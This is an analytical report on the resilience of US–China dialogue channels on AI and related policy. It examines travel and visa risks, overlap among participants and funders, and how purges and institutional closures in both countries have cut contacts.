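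Chinese visitors also have reasons to worry. In 2020 American prosecutors charged five Chinese scientists at universities in California and Indiana with hiding possible military connections on their visa applications. According to The World, prosecutors dropped the charges in July 2021 after an FBI report indicated that such offences were often unrelated to technology theft.

USCET's working group found that incidents involving American students and scholars in China remain extremely rare, though a few well-known exit bans and visa refusals worry travellers and their universities. Sacks and others kept going to China in 2026, so the fear does not stop everyone. It probably has the most effect on people who have never been there and can't judge the risk from experience.

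### The closed borders of 2020–2022

To slow the spread of Covid-19, the United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in China from February 2020 until November 2021. China shut out almost all foreigners in late March 2020, including most who already held visas. It relaxed the controls in stages and ended quarantine for arrivals in January 2023. Neither government was trying to stop the AI dialogues, so the period gives some idea of what happens to them when a single cause halts travel.

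The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was still meeting by video in April 2022. The two defence ministries also held policy talks by secure video in September 2021, and Biden and Xi held a video summit that November.

New channels did worse, or at least appeared later. The International Dialogues on AI Safety first met in October 2023, nine months after China reopened its borders. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 may explain the timing just as well, since it made AI safety a more pressing subject. Still, building trust over video is harder for strangers than for colleagues who already know one another.

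Online meetings also offer less privacy. Sacks told NPR that Track 2 participants speak more candidly because nobody expects a public consensus. Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on the US National Security Council, recalled that after China cut military talks in 2022, the US government used Track 2 dialogues to test ideas for resuming them. An official might hesitate to raise such an idea on a video call that someone could record.

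The lasting loss was probably future expertise. About 11,000 Americans studied in China in 2019, and USCET puts the present number below 2,000 a year. Several US government programmes that paid for study there closed during the pandemic and have not resumed. Politics also kept students away, so the border closure explains only part of the fall.

China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay by Yaqi Li, cites the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue's survival through the pandemic as a sign of resilience. Li argues that if one channel closed, professional relationships would sustain cooperation through others. The pandemic supports Li's argument when borders close, but a government that wanted to stop contact could also tell its experts not to join video calls.

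### Meeting in a third country

Conveners often avoid the need for a visa from the rival state by meeting in a third country. In 1970 and 1971 Cohen travelled to Ottawa to talk to China's new ambassador to Canada, because Chinese officials could not come to the United States and Americans could not go to China. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has since met in Milan, Bali, Dubai and Munich. Li lists five sessions of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, three of them in third countries, at Ditchley Park, Venice and London.

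| Meeting place | Chinese delegates need | American delegates need |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Exit permission where required; US visa | No entry permission |
| Mainland China | No entry permission | Usually a Chinese visa |
| Singapore | Exit permission where required; no visa for short visits | No visa for short visits |
| Switzerland | Exit permission where required; a visa for Europe's Schengen area | No visa for short visits |
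| United Kingdom | Exit permission where required; British visa | No visa for short visits, but online authorisation |

Invented figures can illustrate how much meeting in a third country helps. Suppose Beijing refuses exit permission to all its delegates 10% of the time. When it grants permission, the United States keeps out the whole Chinese delegation 20% of the time, and a third country does so 5% of the time. Two dialogues that both meet in the United States would then both fail 28% of the time, because either government can stop both. Moving one to a third country cuts this to about 11%. Moving the other to a different third country lowers it only to about 10%, because Beijing can still stop both.

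American sanctions can also apply to conferences held abroad. NeurIPS chose Sydney for its main site, but the foundation that runs it is based in San Diego and must follow US law. Some researchers therefore suggested moving the foundation out of American jurisdiction, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. Regulators can relax such rules, as the US Treasury did in 2004 when it reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from countries under embargo.

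A third country's domestic politics can also affect who is invited. Before the AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, the former British prime minister Liz Truss urged the government to withdraw its invitation to China. The government refused, but a different prime minister might have agreed. A third country may also arrest a visitor at another state's request. Canada detained the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou for the United States while she was changing planes in Vancouver, and Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom all have extradition treaties with the United States. Few AI researchers have reason to expect an American warrant, but a company executive might.

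The pandemic also disrupted meetings in third countries. The Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence conference in Singapore, did not take place in 2020 or 2021. It returned in June 2022, and the American and Chinese defence ministers met there while China's border was still largely closed. Ministers could make that trip more easily than professors, who faced quarantine when they got home.

Americans can make short visits to Hong Kong without a visa, and Georgetown University and the University of Hong Kong brought American and Chinese scholars together there in 2026, according to Georgetown's *Georgetown Initiative Convenes Students and Scholars for Second Annual Dialogue* (2026). But Beijing has authority over the city, and the European scholars it sanctioned in 2021 cannot enter Hong Kong or the mainland. A convener worried about Chinese entry bans or detention therefore cannot treat Hong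 Kong as a third country.

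## The same few people, conveners and funders

A dialogue can move to a third country or take up a new subject and still depend on the same people. If one expert sits in three dialogues, an illness, a new job or a refused visa takes that person out of all three. A dialogue with twenty delegates can usually continue without one of them, but it may stop if it loses the person who chooses the guests and persuades officials to allow the meeting.

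### Counting people across channels

An analyst can measure this overlap with a table that has a row for each person, a column for each channel, and a mark for each channel a person takes part in. The analyst can first calculate the share of people with two or more marks, then count the channels that would remain if the person with the most marks left. That count depends on whether a channel is considered lost when any member leaves, which is the strict rule, or only when someone irreplaceable leaves, which is the lenient one.

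Five unofficial channels have published enough names to compare. *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), names the Chinese team for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. CISS (2025) names the chairs and speakers at the Tsinghua–Carnegie session. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists the delegates to the digital economy dialogue. The International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of four joint statements.

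The fifth channel is the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which Singapore organised in April 2025 and May 2026. American and Chinese scientists help write its research agenda, though it is not a bilateral meeting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) credits 120 people.

| Channel and date of list | People named | Also on another list | Main gap |
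|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua, April 2024 | 17 | 3 | The American team |
| Tsinghua–Carnegie, April 2025 | 8 | 3 | Everyone who did not chair or speak |
| Digital economy, October 2025 | 24 | 1 | Earlier rounds |
| International Dialogues, 2023–2025 | 58 | 17 | The London meeting of 2026 |
| Singapore exchange, May 2026 | 120 | 17 | Participants who did not work on the report |

Of the 206 people on the lists, 20 are on more than one. A short table can show all the overlap.

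| Person | Brookings–Tsinghua | Tsinghua–Carnegie | Digital economy | International Dialogues | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| Dong Ting and Lu Chuanying, fellows of CISS | Yes | Yes | | | |
| 17 others, including the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell | | | | Yes | Yes |

Xiao is on the most lists. Under the strict rule, removing her leaves two of the five channels. Under the lenient rule, it probably leaves all five, because CISS has a second deputy director on its Brookings team and the digital economy dialogue had 15 other Chinese delegates. Losing her would affect the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue most.

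The two scientific channels overlap much more at the top. Eight of the 14 members of the Singapore report's steering committee had signed a statement of the International Dialogues, compared with only nine of the other 106 contributors.

Nobody on the three policy lists appears on the two scientific ones, which is fairly good evidence that either group could continue if the other ran into trouble. But the groups are less separate than they appear from the lists. Xiao is also vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* (2026), the institute's founding dean is Xue Lan and its honorary dean is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Both have signed statements of the International Dialogues.

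### Missing and outdated names

The true overlap is probably higher, because some participants stay anonymous. CISS ends its list with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". The count also leaves out the American team. Xu (2025) names its head, Colin Kahl of Stanford University, but no full list of its members turned up.

Other dialogues publish even less. An American participant in a separate dialogue on military AI would speak to DefenseScoop only anonymously, and asked the reporter to hold the story until the meeting was over (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024). I found no delegate list for the Asia Society's dialogue either.

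The count can also be too high, because the lists span more than two years and someone who left one channel before joining another still counts as belonging to both. The sources also differ on a few names. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, marks Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua as a signatory of the Venice statement, while the list used here does not.

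Signatures also show how quickly the participants in a single channel change. Of the 58 people who signed the first four statements of the International Dialogues, 28 signed at least two and six signed all four. About half the signatories at Venice were new, as were about a third at Shanghai. But the four people who started the series in 2023, Yao, Russell, Zhang and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, were all at the fifth meeting in London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

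### Conveners

CISS hosts two of the five channels on the Chinese side, the dialogues with Brookings and Carnegie. If it closed, the other three would still have their organisers. CISS also has contacts outside AI. Its director and Stephen Orlins, who heads the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and sits in the digital economy dialogue, both took part in the committee's *2025 U.S.-China People's Dialogue* (2026), a meeting about culture and information.

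The other conveners each run one channel or none. Losing Brookings would remove the American host of one dialogue, and losing the Safe AI Forum would leave the International Dialogues without the staff who organise them. The forum began as a project under FAR.AI's financial sponsorship and became an independent non-profit in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), so it no longer depends on another organisation's legal and financial standing. It has also changed partners between meetings, working with two research institutes in Shanghai and then with an Oxford University programme in London. Local hosts are evidently replaceable, but nobody has yet had to replace the forum itself.

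The Asia Society calls Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, "the most active Track 2 connector" between the two countries' AI safety communities. Concordia hosts none of the five channels, so it would not appear in a table of hosts. Its founder, Brian Tse, is on the Singapore steering committee, one of its staff was among the report's three lead writers, and two more helped coordinate the work. Concordia also ran the AI safety forum at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2024 and 2025. If it closed, every dialogue would still have its official host, but several would lose people who know whom to call on the other side.

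Tsinghua University is the only institution on all five lists. It houses CISS and employs Yao, Zhang and Xue. If an American sanction or a Chinese order stopped its staff from taking part, the Brookings and Carnegie dialogues would lose their Chinese host, and the International Dialogues would lose two of their four founders. The digital economy dialogue and the Singapore exchange could carry on, so although all five channels rely on Tsinghua, losing it would not close every channel in a set that includes those two.

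### Funders

Brookings names the two private funders of its dialogue with Tsinghua: the Berggruen Institute, which the investor Nicolas Berggruen founded in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest. The Berggruen Institute also co-hosted the Venice meeting of the International Dialogues, and its president signed the statement. The two dialogues have shared this backer, though they have no publicly named member in common.

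Most of the documented money for the Safe AI Forum comes from Good Ventures, a foundation set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures lists two grants to the forum worth $1,167,513 in total, both recommended by Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Coefficient therefore recommended about 72% of the money in these four grants, though the forum may have other donors.

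Until recently, a convener that lost Coefficient's support would have had few other funders to turn to. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that in 2025 Coefficient spent $400 million on AI safety and Longview Philanthropy spent $60 million. Its forecast for 2026 is $1 billion from Coefficient, $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025. The field is becoming less dependent on one donor, but these totals cover every kind of AI safety work. A donor who likes technical research may not want to pay for meetings with Chinese institutions. The Safe AI Forum also takes no money from corporate AI labs, which protects its independence but may exclude some of the richest new donors.

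Contact channels usually lose funding more slowly than they lose permission. The Packard grants each run for 12 months, so the organisers know when the money will end and can look for more, whereas a suspension order comes without such notice. But if Washington restricted charitable spending on contact with China, every American foundation would have to stop funding it at about the same time. Minderoo, which is Australian, might be able to continue.

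### The climate channel of John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua

The climate talks between the United States and China depended for years on two people, John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua. They had dealt with each other under President Obama, when Kerry was secretary of state and Xie was China's chief climate negotiator, and both returned in 2021 as their governments' climate envoys. They met informally at the United Nations climate conference in Egypt in November 2022, while Beijing had the talks suspended. A year later, they agreed to start a joint working group.

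A channel that needs one particular person on each side is more fragile than a channel that needs only one person. If each of the two has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year (an invented figure), the chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

Xie, who was 74 and had been in poor health, stepped down in January 2024, and Kerry, who was 80, left in March. The channel continued without them, which suggests that it did not depend on them personally. John Podesta, a White House adviser, replaced Kerry, and Liu Zhenmin, a former vice foreign minister, replaced Xie. They led a meeting of the working group in Washington that May and another in Beijing in September.

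The channel lapsed only after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. On his first day he ordered the United States to leave the Paris climate agreement. He did not replace Podesta, and the State Department later closed its climate negotiating office. The new envoys, Podesta and Liu, had thus kept the channel open while both governments wanted it. But they never had to revive the talks after a suspension, so nobody knows whether they could have done so without knowing each other as long as Kerry and Xie had.

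The same change of government also removed the American side of the official AI talks. A White House official and an acting State Department envoy had led the American delegation to Geneva in 2024. The Asia Society argues that the channel ended with the transition mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it, rather than institutions that understood advanced AI models and had authority over them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two sides had not held a second round before the election either. Still, the change of president was the root cause that left both the climate and the AI channels without their American leaders, and the coupling factor was that both relied on people who served at the president's pleasure.

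The present arrangement has a similar weakness, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has worked on both the AI dialogue and the incident channel. The Asia Society notes that the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy and that Bessent's small staff will be stretched. If Bessent left, a successor could take over the post quickly but would have few colleagues at the Treasury who know the subject.

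### Yaqi Li's case for personal networks

Yaqi Li sees overlapping personal ties as a strength. In the China Focus essay, Li argues that climate cooperation depended on sponsorship from national leaders and shrank when Trump's first administration withdrew it. Kerry and Xie served as envoys after that, but the lapse in 2025 fits the argument. Li says AI research contact has never needed such sponsorship, since foundations can pay for it and universities can convene it.

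Li writes that former members of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Oxford, now work at Georgetown University, the Carnegie Endowment, Google DeepMind, the British government's AI Security Institute and Concordia AI. Jade Leung, for instance, took professional relationships formed through cross-border research to the British institute, where she became chief technology officer. Li expects such ties to keep cooperation going if one channel closes.

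If the International Dialogues lost their organiser and stopped, the seventeen signatories who have also worked on the Singapore report could raise the same questions at the next exchange without having to get to know one another.

This kind of rerouting works if the people, at least one other channel, and the money to use it survive the closure. All three would survive a host's bankruptcy, a quarrel between two institutes, or most accidents that strike one channel at random.

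Of the 17 people who link the two scientific channels, eight work in mainland China. All eight are very unlikely to drop out for separate reasons in the same year, but the channels could lose them all at once if Beijing stopped approving foreign travel for AI experts. The other nine could still meet, but none of them could give an insider's account of what people at Chinese institutions think.

The policy channels have fewer people to fall back on. Among the 45 people on their three lists, only Xiao connects the digital economy dialogue with the other two. If one of the 45 dropped out at random, the chance of losing Xiao would be about 2%, but anyone who wanted to cut the link would only need to stop her from taking part.

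Li's own evidence also points to a dependency. Tse of Concordia AI and Fynn Heide, a co-founder of the Safe AI Forum, both came through the same Oxford centre. Their shared background probably makes it easier for them to cooperate, but an accusation against the centre, even an unfair one, could make officials suspicious of both organisations. Losing a funder that both relied on would be worse, because they would still need money for travel, however well they knew each other.

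Even if contact is successfully rerouted, it may not replace everything a closed channel did. Li acknowledges that the American researchers in these dialogues work largely apart from the analysts who brief Congress. Researchers who moved from one unofficial meeting to another would stay in touch with Chinese colleagues, but they might pass no more of what they learned to the government than before.

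Li's examples show that dialogues have survived political shocks, and the record of rounds supports this. But in none of them did a dialogue close and its members continue elsewhere. The argument that contact can be rerouted is plausible when only one channel fails, but it is untested for AI dialogues.

### Why conveners invite the same people

Few people have the trust, language, seniority and access that a convener looks for, so separate conveners tend to choose the same ones.

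Trust takes years to build. At one session of the military AI dialogue that DefenseScoop covered, a Chinese participant suggested that 75% would be an acceptable level of safety and asked whether the cost of an accident would be one dead American. An American who was present could not tell whether this was a joke. The group kept meeting, though two delegations of strangers might well have gone home.

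Even people fluent in English or Chinese have to learn how the other side uses its terms. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told DefenseScoop that the two sides talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both put their definitions in writing. One side might say "system" where the other said "platform". The digital economy delegates had a similar problem with the Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean both safety and security. Newcomers have to learn these differences before they can contribute much, so conveners have good reason to invite people who already know them.

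Organisers who want senior participants have even fewer people to choose from. If they want a Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, they have hardly anyone to ask except Yao. Senior people also tend to be old, so those who give a dialogue its authority are often among the first it will need to replace. Yao turns 80 in December 2026.

Access to officials is scarce in both countries. The American team in Thailand met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to see them again afterwards, and its anonymous member said former officials could debrief old colleagues "over a beer". The Asia Society reports that China's Foreign Ministry depends heavily on outside experts, including those at the Tsinghua institute where Xue, Fu and Xiao hold posts. A convener who left out people with this access to avoid overlap would have a more independent dialogue,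 but fewer officials would hear about it.

Continuity also makes the work better. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) drew on 14 rounds of talks with Brookings, and all five of its authors had already been on the Chinese team in 2024. But relying on the same people narrows the range of opinion. When aisafetychina collected Chinese expert views on the new official dialogue in May 2026, two of the three scholars it profiled were from CISS.

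Overlap will probably grow with the number of dialogues. In October 2025 the digital economy delegates suggested starting a separate discussion of AI. It would count as another channel, but if the same two organisations convened it and invited the delegates who already knew the subject, it would start with most of the old dialogue's dependencies. The delegates also recommended bringing AI companies into such dialogues. Company engineers would be new participants with knowledge that the regulars lack, although some Chinese engineers may now need official approval to travel.

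## Purges, dismissals and closures that remove a whole community of contacts

In a purge, a government removes many officials within a short time, usually accusing them of wrongdoing, and their replacements cannot safely consult them. The replacements may never learn what the two sides had settled informally or which proposals had already failed. By contrast, when John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua retired from the climate talks, their successors could still call them for advice.

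Ordinary turnover removes people more or less at random, but investigators may target people because of their foreign contacts. Suppose ten people in a ministry of 100 regularly meet Americans. If 20 people leave by chance, about two of those ten will be among them. If investigators treat meetings with Americans as suspicious, they could remove all ten and end the ministry's contact with its rival, even though 90% of the staff would remain.

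### From investigation to silence to replacement

Liu Jianchao headed the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party, which manages the party's relations with foreign parties and think tanks. In January 2024 he led the Chinese side of a dialogue with the Asia Society in New York (Asia Society, 2024). He promised there to promote "Track 1.5 diplomacy", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese diplomat Liu Jianchao pledges stronger ties with US*. Many observers expected him to become foreign minister.

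Liu Jianchao's last reported meetings took place in Algiers on 29 and 30 July 2025, according to Caixin's *62岁中联部原部长刘建超被开除党籍* (2026). The authorities took him away for questioning in early August and searched his house, according to unnamed sources in Interaksyon's *Prominent Chinese diplomat Liu Jianchao taken for questioning, sources say* (2025). They announced nothing, so foreigners who dealt with him noticed only that he had stopped appearing. He missed three events he would normally have attended, including a meeting with the president of the US-China Business Council. Trivium China's *Frontrunner for foreign minister reportedly detained by authorities* (2025) cautioned that he might only be helping with someone else's case.

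A foreign partner can do little at this stage. Deputies don't know whether their chief will return, so they have reason to postpone decisions. A friendly letter to the missing official may reach an investigator instead.

By 30 September the party had appointed Liu Haixing to run the department. It confirmed Liu Jianchao's expulsion, for serious violations of discipline and law, only on 29 October 2026, fifteen months after the Algiers trip. State media confirmed a record 33 expulsions that day, including his, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled* (2026).

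| Official | Last seen in public | Successor named | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin Gang, foreign minister | June 2023 | July 2023 | 1 month |
| Li Shangfu, defence minister | August 2023 | December 2023 | 4 months |
| He Weidong, vice chairman of the Central Military Commission | March 2025 | October 2025 | 7 months |
| Liu Jianchao, head of the International Department | July 2025 | September 2025 | 2 months |

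Qin Gang disappeared a week after receiving Secretary of State Antony Blinken in Beijing. Washington lost little contact, because Wang Yi, who had been foreign minister for almost a decade before Qin, stood in for him at once. Wang met Blinken in Jakarta in mid-July, before Beijing had formally removed Qin. However, the European Union's foreign policy chief had to put off a visit to China until October.

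Li Shangfu's successor, Dong Jun, first spoke to his American counterpart in April 2024, nearly eight months after Li's last appearance. Robertson (2024), in *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*, described the call as part of a wider resumption. But the purge may have shortened the wait by removing a minister who was under American sanctions, which had been an obstacle to talks.

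In these few cases, losing one senior official delayed contact with the Americans by between almost nothing and about a year. Finding a successor took one to seven months, and the rest of the delay depended on how soon the successor met the Americans. Quarrels between the governments also affected that timing, so about a year is an upper limit on the delay caused by the loss itself.

### The dialogues Liu Jianchao left behind

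The dialogue with the Asia Society continued without Liu. According to Newsgd's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing*, the third round took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026, about 40 people took part, and artificial intelligence was among the subjects. Liu Haixing gave the keynote speech. The day before, the American delegates had met Wang Huning, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's small top leadership group, according to Xinhua's *Wang Huning meets US delegates attending third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue* (2026).

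Almost 32 months separate this round from the New York meeting, and no other round turned up in between. Liu disappeared nearly 19 months into that gap, so his removal can explain at most the last 13 months, which also included a trade conflict.

The International Department also holds a dialogue with officials of the Democratic and Republican parties. The EastWest Institute, a New York think tank, ran the tenth round in December 2017 (EastWest Institute, *10th U.S.-China High-Level Political Party Leaders Dialogue*). The institute closed in early 2021, and by that September the Bush China Foundation had taken over and held the twelfth round by video. A political parties dialogue also met in November 2026, according to a headline carried beside CRI's *Kineski i američki odbrambeni resori održavaju dijalog i koordinaciju na različitim nivoima* (2026). If this was the same series, it has continued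 after losing both an American host and a Chinese patron.

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI did not depend on Liu's department, and its meetings seem unaffected by his fall. It met in Dubai in November 2025, less than four months after he disappeared, and spent part of the session discussing what each side means by "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS.

### Generals who had talked to Washington

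On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of General Zhang Youxia and General Liu Zhenli. Zhang was a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the Chinese armed forces, and was outranked there only by Xi Jinping. Liu was chief of the commission's Joint Staff Department. The party expelled both men in September, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026).

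Zhang and Liu Zhenli had both dealt with Americans. In August 2024 Zhang received Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and more contact between theatre commanders followed, according to StratNews Global's *China's Military Purge Raises Fresh Uncertainty Over Taiwan and U.S. Ties*. Plans to include the commanders responsible for Taiwan have since stalled, and several officers who were due to take part appear to have lost their posts. Former American officials in Reuters' *Fall of top Chinese general stirs US uncertainty about China's military* (2026) considered Zhang an important contact. Unnamed Western officials told Bloomberg that Liu had been the most effective Chinese contact for managing risk because he was more willing than others to keep channels open, according to Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping's military purges leave him increasingly powerful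 but isolated*. His successor may be less willing to do so.

The best figures come from the US National Defense University's database of Chinese military diplomacy. *From Pandemic to Purges* (Saunders and King, 2026) counts senior Chinese officers' meetings with counterparts from all foreign countries, which fell from 86 in 2024 to 53 in 2025. The number held abroad fell from 43 to 18. Officers under investigation normally may not travel or meet foreigners, so contact can drop long before a purge becomes public. Zhang held 18 such meetings in 2023, nine in 2024 and one in 2025, all before the ministry announced anything.

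Dong Jun's meetings fell by only a quarter, from 57 to 43, while those of other senior officers fell by about two thirds, from 29 to 10. The purge therefore left a channel that once had several senior officers relying mostly on Dong. He was himself reportedly under investigation in early 2025 and met no foreign counterpart for three months. In September 2024, four officers held 25 meetings around a defence forum in Beijing. A year later, Dong was the only officer holding such meetings, and he held 13.

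The decline varied by country and by kind of contact. Saunders and King list the United States among the countries the Chinese military favoured with its remaining meetings, and Dong called and met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in autumn 2025. They also found that the purges had little effect on joint exercises and port visits, which do not require a general each time.

Lower-ranking officers also kept meeting. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, with a senior colonel leading the Chinese side and a Pentagon civilian leading the American side, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Later that month the two militaries held their maritime safety talks in Shanghai, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). These are the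 officers who would discuss procedures for a warning about a malfunctioning AI system, but in a real emergency someone senior would have to decide whether to believe the warning.

Unofficial contact on AI also continued. The Brookings–Tsinghua group met in Munich on 11 February 2026, 18 days after the announcement about Zhang. According to CISS, the Chinese delegation at that month's Track 2 meeting in New York included Yao Qin, a former deputy director of the defence ministry's office for foreign military relations. But Western officials told reporters that they now rarely meet senior Chinese officers, even at academic and policy events, where such meetings used to be common.

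### The American closures of 2025

The US government used public written orders to close or empty several bodies that had hosted foreign experts. On 19 February 2025 President Trump ordered the US Institute of Peace to be cut to the minimum the law requires. Congress had founded the institute in 1984 to study and help settle conflicts abroad. Its China work included a 2021 volume in which American and Chinese experts wrote about nuclear stability. In March the administration removed most of the board and took over the building, and by the end of the month it had dismissed nearly all the headquarters staff.

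A second order, on 14 March, named the Wilson Center, a research institute that Congress had created in 1968. The center housed the Kissinger Institute on China and the United States and the Kennan Institute, which had brought Soviet and later Russian scholars to Washington since the 1970s. The center's president resigned on 1 April, and two days later most of the staff were on leave.

The root cause was the administration's campaign to shrink the government. The coupling factor was that Congress had created both closed bodies and both took federal money, though they were set up to work at some distance from the president. Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment and the Asia Society are private, so the orders did not apply to them. Neither closed body hosted any of the six AI channels.

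The orders did not single out people for meeting foreigners. Those who lost their jobs could speak publicly, sue, or take their contacts to another institution, none of which a detained Chinese official can do. Some staff of the Institute of Peace got their jobs back for a few weeks after a federal judge ruled the takeover unlawful in May, but an appeals court suspended that ruling in June, and the administration dismissed them again in July. But staff who move to another institution can't take their old institute's budget, its archive or its standing to send official invitations.

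The National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security led the American delegation to the AI talks in Geneva in 2024. In April 2025 Trump dismissed the new holder of that post, David Feith, and several colleagues after the activist Laura Loomer questioned their loyalty. The following month the White House put about 100 of the council's staff on leave in one day. The Geneva channel had already lapsed, so these cuts did not end it, but they left the council with fewer people who would have known how to restart it.

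In April 2026 the White House pushed out Collin Burns, four days after he took over the government's main centre for testing advanced AI models, because he had worked for the AI company Anthropic. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) reports the dismissal and notes that the centre's staff had not seriously engaged with Chinese AI safety researchers. The dismissal therefore ended no existing contact with China, but it showed technical experts that past employment could end a government career.

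### The Institute of Pacific Relations, 1925–1960

The Institute of Pacific Relations, an earlier unofficial channel, lost members to a purge in Moscow and was then broken by an investigation in Washington. YMCA leaders, academics and businessmen founded it in Honolulu in 1925 so that private citizens could discuss disputes around the Pacific. Today it would count as Track 2. Each country had a national council, and members met every two or three years. The Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations paid much of the cost. Chinese and Japanese members met in Shanghai in October 1931, about a month after Japanese troops seized the Manchurian city of Mukden.

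A Soviet council joined the institute in 1934. In 1936 the institute's secretary general, Edward Carter, and the editor of its journal, Owen Lattimore, travelled to Moscow to discuss what the Soviet members would contribute. That August Soviet delegates came to the conference at Yosemite in California, including Vladimir Romm, the Washington correspondent of the newspaper *Izvestia*.

Moscow recalled Romm within months. In January 1937 he testified as a witness at one of Stalin's show trials that he had carried letters between a defendant, Karl Radek, and the exiled Leon Trotsky. The authorities shot him that March. He could be accused of meeting Trotsky in Paris because he had been posted abroad.

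The purge also killed specialists who might have taken over such contacts. In November 1937 Soviet police executed Nikolai Nevsky, a scholar who had lived in Japan for 14 years, and his Japanese wife on charges of spying for Japan. The head of the Soviet council survived, but no Soviet delegation attended the institute's conferences again.

Governments had some reason to watch these meetings. Hotsumi Ozaki, a journalist in the Japanese delegation at Yosemite, belonged to a Soviet spy ring, and Japan hanged him in 1944. Frederick Vanderbilt Field, who had run the institute's American council, worked closely with the Communist Party. Lattimore defended the Moscow trials in the institute's journal in 1938, a year after Romm's death.

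The attack on the American side began in 1944, when Alfred Kohlberg, a textile importer, accused the institute of spreading communist views on China. It grew after the Chinese communists won the civil war in 1949 and senators looked for Americans to blame. In February 1951, investigators for a Senate subcommittee under Pat McCarran seized the institute's old files from a barn on Carter's farm in Massachusetts. Over the following year, the subcommittee heard 66 witnesses and questioned Lattimore for 12 days. It used records of the 1936 talks in Moscow as evidence against the men who had held them. In its July 1952 report, the subcommittee called Lattimore "a conscious articulate instrument of the Soviet conspiracy".

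Prosecutors charged Lattimore with perjury, but a judge threw out the main counts and the government dropped the case in 1955. By then the foundations had stopped funding the institute. The tax authorities withdrew its exemption the same year. The institute eventually won the exemption back in court but dissolved in 1960. The congressional inquiry thus closed a channel among a dozen countries, because the national councils elsewhere lost their international secretariat, which was based in New York and depended on American money.

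American scholars and business leaders founded the National Committee on US–China Relations in 1966, 14 years after McCarran's report. The investigation can't explain the whole gap, because the United States and China had also fought each other in Korea and Beijing admitted few Americans. But the two countries' ambassadors held regular talks from 1955, so in this case official contact recovered before unofficial contact.

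### Fear among those who remain

If one official goes to prison and 50 colleagues then each decline one foreign invitation in five, the lost contact equals that of losing ten more officials. Fear may therefore reduce contact more than the arrest itself does.

How far the effect of a purge spreads depends partly on what colleagues think the offence was. Zhang Youxia's colleagues have at least three explanations. The state stressed "exceptionally large sums of money", according to CNA's *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party* (2026). The Jamestown Foundation's *Zhang Youxia's differences with Xi Jinping led to his purge* finds it most likely that Zhang and Liu Zhenli had disagreed with Xi about how to develop the military. The *Wall Street Journal*, excerpted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News* (2026), reported an allegation that Zhang had leaked information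 about nuclear weapons to the United States.

Beijing has not confirmed the leak allegation, and it may be false. But according to the *Journal*'s sources, some of the highest-ranking officers heard it at a briefing. If so, they had reason to think that contact with Americans could lead to charges, whether or not Zhang was guilty. An officer who can't tell whether Zhang was purged for bribery or for leaking will find it safer to avoid Americans. RSIS's *What Zhang Youxia's Purge Could Mean for China's 21st Party Congress* (2026) forecast that mistrust and anxiety would spread through the whole party-state, though it did so within days of the announcement.

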